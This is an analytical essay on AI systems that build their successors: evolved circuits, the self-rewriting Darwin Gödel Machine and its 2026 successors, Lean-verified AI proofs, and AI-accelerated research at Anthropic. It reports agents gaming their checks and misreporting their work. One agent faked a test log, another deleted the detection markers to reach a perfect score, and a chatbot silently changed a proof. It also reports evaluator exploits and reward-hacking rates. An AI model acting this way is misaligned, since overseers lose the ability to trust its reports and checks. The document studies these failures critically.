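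For today's learned systems, the strict policy fails whether or not Löb's theorem applies. Nobody has defined, precisely enough to start a proof, what it would mean for a network with billions of weights to serve the same goal as its predecessor. A builder who insisted on a proof would therefore build no such successor. Developers have generally chosen to test instead. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, drops the proof requirement and evaluates its rewrites by how well they perform.

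## Machines found by search and accepted on tests

A builder can also leave the design to a search, in which a computer generates many candidates and keeps those that score best on a test. Nobody needs to understand how the winning candidate works. The search selects only for the score, so the test takes the place of a purpose.

### A circuit that nobody designed

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, University of Sussex, 1996) describes an early example of a circuit found by search. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small components, called cells, that software can reconnect. The search controlled a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, whose settings took up 1,800 bits.

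The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The next generation's other 49 strings were mutated and recombined copies of strings from the current generation, with high scorers more likely to become parents. At about five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations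 took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best one put out a constant 5 volts. After 650 generations, the best circuit had begun to respond differently to the two tones. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, which gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would get zero. Otherwise, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a few points, and the search got stuck on them.

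### What the circuit depended on

Thompson fixed the circuit's cells at constant values, one after another, to see which ones affected its performance. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work less well, and in one case much less well. He suspected they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects on their neighbours.

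Human designers normally rule out such effects by treating each cell as an on/off switch and limiting how the parts interact. Thompson's search selected circuits only by their output, so they could use any physical property of the chip.

Some of those properties were specific to the chip and temperature used in the search. The chip had been at 31 °C during the search, give or take five degrees. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

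But the circuit also worked at frequencies that the search had never used, giving a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. The test covered only two tones, on one part of one chip, within a range of about ten degrees. Outside those conditions the circuit was reliable in some respects and unreliable in others, and nobody could tell which from its score.

Thompson's planned remedy was to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He did not promise success, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

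Later analysis explained much of the circuit, but not its central function, timing the input pulse. In each cycle, the input stays high for 50 millionths of a second in the faster tone and 500 in the slower. The circuit settles into a fixed state almost at once and stays inactive until the input drops. It then produces the correct output within 200 billionths of a second, although the analysts could measure nothing that had been timing the pulse. Their best guess was a stray electrical charge that slowly builds up or drains away. A simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy made from separate chips. The analysts did explain how the unconnected cells affect the circuit. These cells lie along the path of signals whose timing is critical, and they slightly alter the signals' delays.

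Even this partial explanation gave some assurance that the tests could not. Some circuits behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a five-second test would almost certainly miss the change. This circuit returns to the same fixed state in every cycle of the input, so such a delayed failure is very unlikely.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The same approach can produce a line of successors if each candidate helps make the next. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to do programming tasks. The team relies on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because it thinks the proofs Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires are impossible in practice.

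The agent rewrites only its harness, the surrounding code that gives the language model its tools and instructions, while the model itself never changes.

1. An archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.

2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.

3. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark results and proposes a new feature.

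4. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.

5. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.

6. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The team ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python software, while Polyglot covers several programming languages. The table shows the share of tasks the best agent solved on a subset of each benchmark.

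| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always rewrite the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always rewrite the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Its improvements were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

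The archive made the biggest difference. Twice in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored lower than its parent but had descendants that outperformed all their ancestors. A search that rewrote only the highest scorer would probably have abandoned those branches.

Self-modification mattered less than one would expect from the system's name. When the starting agent wrote every change, the best score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So nearly two-thirds of the gain was possible without any agent becoming better at improving agents.

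### How much of the gain was real

An agent's score on the tasks used to select it can overstate its ability, as the Polyglot results show. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used for selection, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent solved about 14% of both. The best agent may have been partly fitted to the 50 tasks, and it may also have been lucky on them.

Luck alone can have a large effect on the best score. Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each with a 30% chance of solving any given task. On a test of 50 tasks, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the highest score would typically be around 46%.

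Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the winners in settings not used in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the starting agent's 20%. When the team replaced the language model inside the SWE-bench agent with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19%.

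The team concludes that the improvements carry over between models, but the Polyglot agent's results hardly support this. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent solved 36.8% of tasks, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent. Some of the Polyglot agent's changes apparently made up for weaknesses in the model it evolved with.

### A perfect score without a solution

The coding agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's summary of research it took part in, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed a set of tests it had never run. Because the log became part of the text the agent worked from, the agent went on as if the code had passed.

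The researchers tried to have the system fix this fault. They added code that put markers in the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the language model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents earned up to 2 points for avoiding this and using real tools. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents, because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

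Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 with changes that dealt with part of the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line. It removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checking code could no longer find any imitation, even though the agent's language model could still invent tool results.

Nothing about the score was suspicious. The researchers noticed the trick because the system records every change, so they could see what the agent had done to its code.

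Outsiders sometimes do the inspection. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented another system, which wrote code to speed up calculations on graphics chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of this code was bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation, and credited a Twitter user who had examined it. The problem predates language models that write code. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a robot gripper from 2017 that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

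### Self-rewriting agents in 2026

The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into proposals for new features. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code an agent can rewrite. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its code, so the change matters most for tasks such as judging research papers, where improvement has no such effect.

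The new system roughly matched the old one on Polyglot, although nobody had tailored it to coding. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Its best agents were right 71% of the time in the median run, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent had scored zero, but only because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. A version of the old system that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, and the new system's lead over it was not statistically significant.

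In another task, agents wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. They practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The evolved agents usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while agents from the adapted older system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

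The team then tested whether the ability to improve agents carried over to a new subject. It took agents evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the starting agent typically made no improvement, and agents from the older system made almost none. The new system's agents made substantial progress, nearly all of it due to their better procedure for making changes. This is stronger evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising benchmark score, but the team says it does not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

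People still set the tests in these experiments, and in the main ones they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The paper-review test measures agreement with past decisions, not the quality of the papers or the reviews, so an agent could score well by reproducing the reviewers' mistakes.

Other systems from 2026 mostly change how the search uses its results. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how productive its whole line of descent is. Before making a change, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) can compare how agents from different lines handled the same task. Its users supply the benchmark.

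Several teams have also studied whether the gains are real. *RRSI* (2026) warns that when a search reuses the same tasks every round, noise or a better fit to those tasks can look like self-improvement. Its method restricts both the changes agents propose and the changes the system accepts. The resulting harnesses did better on new tasks and other benchmarks, and cost less to run than those from an unrestricted search.

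A search can also change behaviour that its test does not measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) examined reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the goal behind it. On 38 cases that the search had not used, the starting agent did this 55% of the time, a later agent 39% and a still later one 32%. An agent designed by people also did it 39% of the time. The difference between that agent and the 32% agent is about three cases, so it is weak evidence that the evolved agent was less prone to reward hacking. The fall from 55% is more substantial, but the researchers could not say which rewrites caused it, and nothing in the selection guaranteed that the rate would fall.

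*Harness^2* (2026) goes furthest in removing the outside test. Its system tries to improve its own harness while working through a stream of tasks once, without access to the correct answers. This suits real use, where nobody has prepared those answers, but it leaves the system with no outside check on whether a change was an improvement.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, considers this kind of check the main obstacle. He says in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak 2026), an article for *Der Spiegel*, that people still decide which code an AI should improve, and that if a system cannot evaluate its own work, self-improvement may stop after one round. Jeff Clune, a senior member of both Zhang teams, is more optimistic and puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

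### When passing a test is enough

Most engineering depends on tests. Manufacturers crash cars and drug companies run trials because they cannot prove that their products will work. Testing works best when failures are easy to see and undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine met both conditions for ordinary faults. Nearly half of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly, but they did no harm because the system detected them in the first few tasks and discarded them. Every agent ran in an isolated environment with a time limit, and earlier versions remained in the archive.

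A test is weaker evidence when a search has used it to choose the machine, because the search keeps any machine that passes, for whatever reason. By contrast, an engineer who designs a bridge from the laws of mechanics and then parks loaded lorries on it learns something new, because the lorries had no part in the design.

Suppose a search generates a million candidates, of which 100 solve the problem and 1,000 pass the test without solving it. The test rejects almost 99.9% of the candidates, but 91% of those it accepts do not solve the problem. If the problem is harder and only 10 candidates solve it, that share rises to 99%. Unless cheating also becomes harder, the danger is therefore greatest on the hardest problems, where a builder most needs a more capable successor.

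Testing on new tasks of the same kind exposes luck and overfitting, but not a faulty measure like the one in Wiener's war game. The agent that removed the markers could have earned a perfect score on a thousand more tasks, and Thompson's circuit could have passed a thousand more trials at 31 °C. Thompson found the circuit's weakness by changing the temperature, and the researchers found the agent's by reading its code.

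People could read the code because the agent could change only its harness, which is ordinary Python. Zhang and colleagues hope to let future versions rewrite how the language model itself is trained. The archive would then show how the training procedure had changed, but the effects would be spread over billions of numerical weights, where nobody could spot a missing marker by reading.

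## Machine-written mathematics and what a proof checker confirms

A mathematical proof is easier to trust than a network of numerical weights because a small program can check it line by line, however long it is and whoever wrote it. Mathematics is therefore the most favorable case for a builder who wants to rely on outputs that no person could produce or read. In 2026, AI systems began to produce such outputs for some of the best-known open problems.

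### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. The AI results described below use one called Lean. Introductory slides from New Mexico State University begin by defining an odd number, and a simple theorem about odd numbers shows how this works.

1. The user writes definitions. A whole number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, and even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.

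2. The user writes the formal statement, which is the claim to prove: for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, if both are odd, then *m* + *n* is even.

3. The user writes a proof. Since *m* and *n* are odd, *m* = 2*a* + 1 and *n* = 2*b* + 1 for some *a* and *b*. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), so *a* + *b* + 1 is the number that the definition of "even" asks for.

4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and theorems it has already checked. If the proof had offered *a* + *b* instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because 2(*a* + *b*) is two less than the sum.

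People rarely write every small step themselves. They use commands that search for the steps, or ask an AI system to write the whole proof, but the kernel checks every proof. As with Amin's gate, nobody has to trust whoever proposes the proof, as long as the kernel works. Most proofs use Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

A user who cannot yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept the rest with a warning. In August 2026 OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results by its Astra model, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry".

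### What a successful check leaves open

The kernel confirms the formal statement, which may differ from what people meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Anyone who reads such a formula as ordinary arithmetic will misunderstand what Lean has proved.

A larger example comes from the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI system had taken six hours to solve number 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. A proof checker confirmed the proof. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the problem existed in two versions and the system had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and mistakenly left out an important condition in two of them. The system correctly proved the version without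 that condition, which follows from a known result.

One precaution is to have other people write the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can word it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before anyone offered a Lean proof of it.

A proof can also rest on added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. This is easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones.

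Finally, the kernel may have a bug. If it accepted a single false theorem, it could be used to prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Running the proof through checkers written by different programmers reduces this risk, as a second compiler does in Wheeler's method. Programmers can also prove that a checker follows Lean's rules correctly. But a proof that the rules themselves never lead to a contradiction has to assume more than Lean does, just as the machine at the dam needed a stronger system than its successor's.

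Bugs in a proof checker matter more when a machine is searching for anything the checker will accept, because a mathematician trying to prove a theorem is unlikely to hit on one by accident. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 AI agents, one found a flaw in the system that evaluated proofs, and some of the others also used it to get credit for problems they had not solved, according to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026).

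### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians had to decide whether to accept proofs they could not read long before AI systems wrote any. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, which a computer checked in more than a thousand hours. Other mathematicians could follow the reduction but could not check all the computer's work by hand, and some doubted that the result was a proof.

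The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the same share as in a grocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. Although the referees could not check every calculation, they reported after years of work that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, and a leading journal published it in 2005.

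Formal proofs settled both cases. Georges Gonthier completed one for the four-colour theorem in 2005, and Hales and his colleagues finished theirs for the Kepler conjecture in 2014, more than a decade after Hales started the project. Neither made the argument short enough to read, but people could now rely on a general-purpose kernel and a statement short enough to examine, instead of thousands of lines of code written for one problem. The authors also understood the strategy of their own proofs, which is not always true of the proofs that AI systems now write.

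### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians have long tried to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a solution that "blows up", meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

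Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that both projects used Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A proof checker cannot help with such a dispute because it does not test where an idea came from. The same problem had arisen in August, when experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of Astra's ten results used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

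OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not show that the written one is correct. Their simple example is the claim that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and returned a Lean proof that passed. A user who looked only at the result would have thought that the original argument was right.

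They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. One step in the written proof bounds the size of a function and its derivatives, given bounds on another function *F*. To control the first *m* derivatives, the written version uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the closest theorem in the Lean code uses *m* + 5, so the Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more. In another step, about pressure, the written and Lean versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

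The Lean proof still reaches its conclusion with the weaker step, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use the manuscript's stronger estimate elsewhere, because Lean has not checked it.

They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose. Like Rice's theorem, which is about all possible programs, this result is about all possible texts, so experts can still compare one paper with one Lean file. But that comparison is slow, and automatic translation was supposed to avoid it.

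No outside group appears to have publicly certified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Under the Clay Institute's prize rules, as summarised in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication. The proof could not meet these conditions before late 2028.

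### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

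About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human checking has been much patchier, and there seems to be no public count of the manuscripts that outside experts have read in full. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof.

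The first serious error emerged within a day. A wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one manuscript, and two others depended on a construction from it, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, summarizing Scientific American's reporting, credits outside experts.

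The seventeen manuscripts, about 2.4% of the total, reflect only the faults that people had found and OpenAI had acted on by then, so 2.4% is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is concerned about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean.

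Older systems did much worse. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 open Erdős problems. Of the 200 answers that experts could clearly assess, 137 were wrong and 6.5% were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. The October model is clearly far stronger, so those results are weak evidence about its manuscripts. A better estimate would require data on the attempts that OpenAI left out. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

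Poor writing makes the unchecked manuscripts harder to assess. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof can establish its theorem even if it is unreadable, but mathematicians have almost no way to tell whether an unreadable manuscript without one is right. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

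### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read the code.

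The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement. The checks dealt with each way in which a Lean proof can mislead:

- Two tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Sutherland also tested whether the proof led to other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

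- Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis anywhere.

- Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one. One of these two, con-leche, took about three and a quarter minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

- Lean files can contain code that runs during checking and might interfere with it. The groups therefore extracted the proof in a form that cannot run anything and checked that.

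This is strong evidence, and none of it depends on trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. The joint certificate covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised hypothesis, for a wider family of functions, and Sutherland's checks included statements related to it.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge has acknowledged that it uses techniques he has not mastered. His critics include Brian Conrad, who objected to his releasing a proof he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

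Conrad's objection matters if the purpose of a proof is to teach people why something is true. A builder can use the theorem now, but still needs someone to explain the argument in order to adapt the method to a different problem or judge which variations might work.

### Building on an unchecked result

Mathematicians relied on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century before anyone proved it, and they did so safely by stating it as an assumption. A theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" would have stayed correct, though useless, if the hypothesis had turned out to be false. Readers always knew which results depended on the hypothesis, and the certified proof makes many of those results unconditional at once.

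The two manuscripts invalidated by OpenAI's sign error had no such protection, because the model that wrote them treated the faulty construction as established. When a result like this fails, the theorems built on it may still be true, but their proofs no longer hold. Someone has to find every later result that used it and check whether each can be proved another way.

Lean makes that search much easier. If someone replaces a faulty proof with "sorry", Lean can identify the theorems that depend on the gap. Large Lean projects often have a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every formalised statement and how they depend on one another. Ordinary papers record these connections only through citations, which may be missing or vague.

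A flawed proof can still contain useful ideas. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Heawood then used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken later developed the method further. Mathematicians could save the method because they understood Kempe's argument, which would be harder with a machine's proof that nobody could follow.

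If a paper uses ten unchecked results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If several share a source, they may all fail together, as OpenAI's three manuscripts did.

Building on an unchecked result is therefore reasonable when the work is exploratory, the assumption is stated openly and a failure would waste little more than time. The case is weaker when people will act on the outcome before anyone checks it, especially if a safer method exists. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is always correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the test might accept a number that is not prime, which could weaken an encryption key. Programmers usually prefer Michael Rabin's version, which tries values at random. A number that is not prime passes each trial with a probability of at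 most 1/4, so the probability that it passes 20 in a row is less than one in a trillion. The proof of that bound doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

AI systems can also build on a mistake much faster than people can. OpenAI estimates that its average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If a model produced one result every three hours and used each in the next, it could build eight results on a false one in the day it took to find the sign error. A developer could prevent this by requiring a Lean proof of each result before the model reuses it. This would work for theorems, but nobody knows how to state formally that an AI system is safe, so no proof checker can settle whether one is.

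## How far AI systems now build their successors

AI developers already let current models do much of the work of building the next one, though they have no proof that it will be safe. The models write code, run experiments and look for mistakes, while people set the goals and approve the results. As the models produce more, people examine a smaller share of their output, and outsiders see even less.

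### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure leaves out experimental code and short scripts, which are not merged into the code that the whole company relies on. With those included, the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more.

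The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

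The company also runs a narrower test on every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

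The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. If 98% of a program's running time is waste, removing the waste makes it 50 times as fast, but if only half is waste, the program can become only twice as fast. Comparing the models with each other and with the skilled person is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

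Success at making code faster is easy to measure by timing the code and checking that it still works correctly. Anthropic also tested a skill that is harder to measure, choosing what to do next in an investigation. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the best model of November 2025 to the researcher in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview in 64%.

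Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chooses badly one time in five, a model with these two success rates would have the better idea in about 29% of cases, so handing it every decision would probably make the research worse.

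The choice of judge is another weakness, because a judge from the same family as the model it grades may favour the same kinds of answer and overlook the same mistakes. Claude also decided which coding sessions counted as successes in a separate measurement, where the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

### Human review as the bottleneck

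Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and explains this by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a code change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three. Even if the writing took no time, the review would still take two hours, so the whole process could never become more than five times as fast.

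The volume of code makes it harder to check. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Reviewing 800 fixes at 15 minutes each would take one person five weeks of full-time work.

Automatic tests can't replace this review. Maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench, according to a March 2026 research update in *Notes* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

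Claude now does part of Anthropic's code review, reading each proposed change before the company merges it. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a useful gain, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users.

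The test also covered only bugs that had caused a known incident. A bug that slightly distorts an experiment's results may never cause one. And according to Anthropic, people wrote the faulty code. A reviewer based on Claude might do worse on code that Claude wrote, because both could miss the same errors.

People who supervise work they did not do can also lose track of it. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

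### METR's assessment of the acceleration

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's list of the information it had access to, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

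METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares rates of improvement, not how capable the models are.

METR is more cautious overall. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

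METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the rate of progress has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%. The 80% estimate is a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved over the same year without AI. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

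Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

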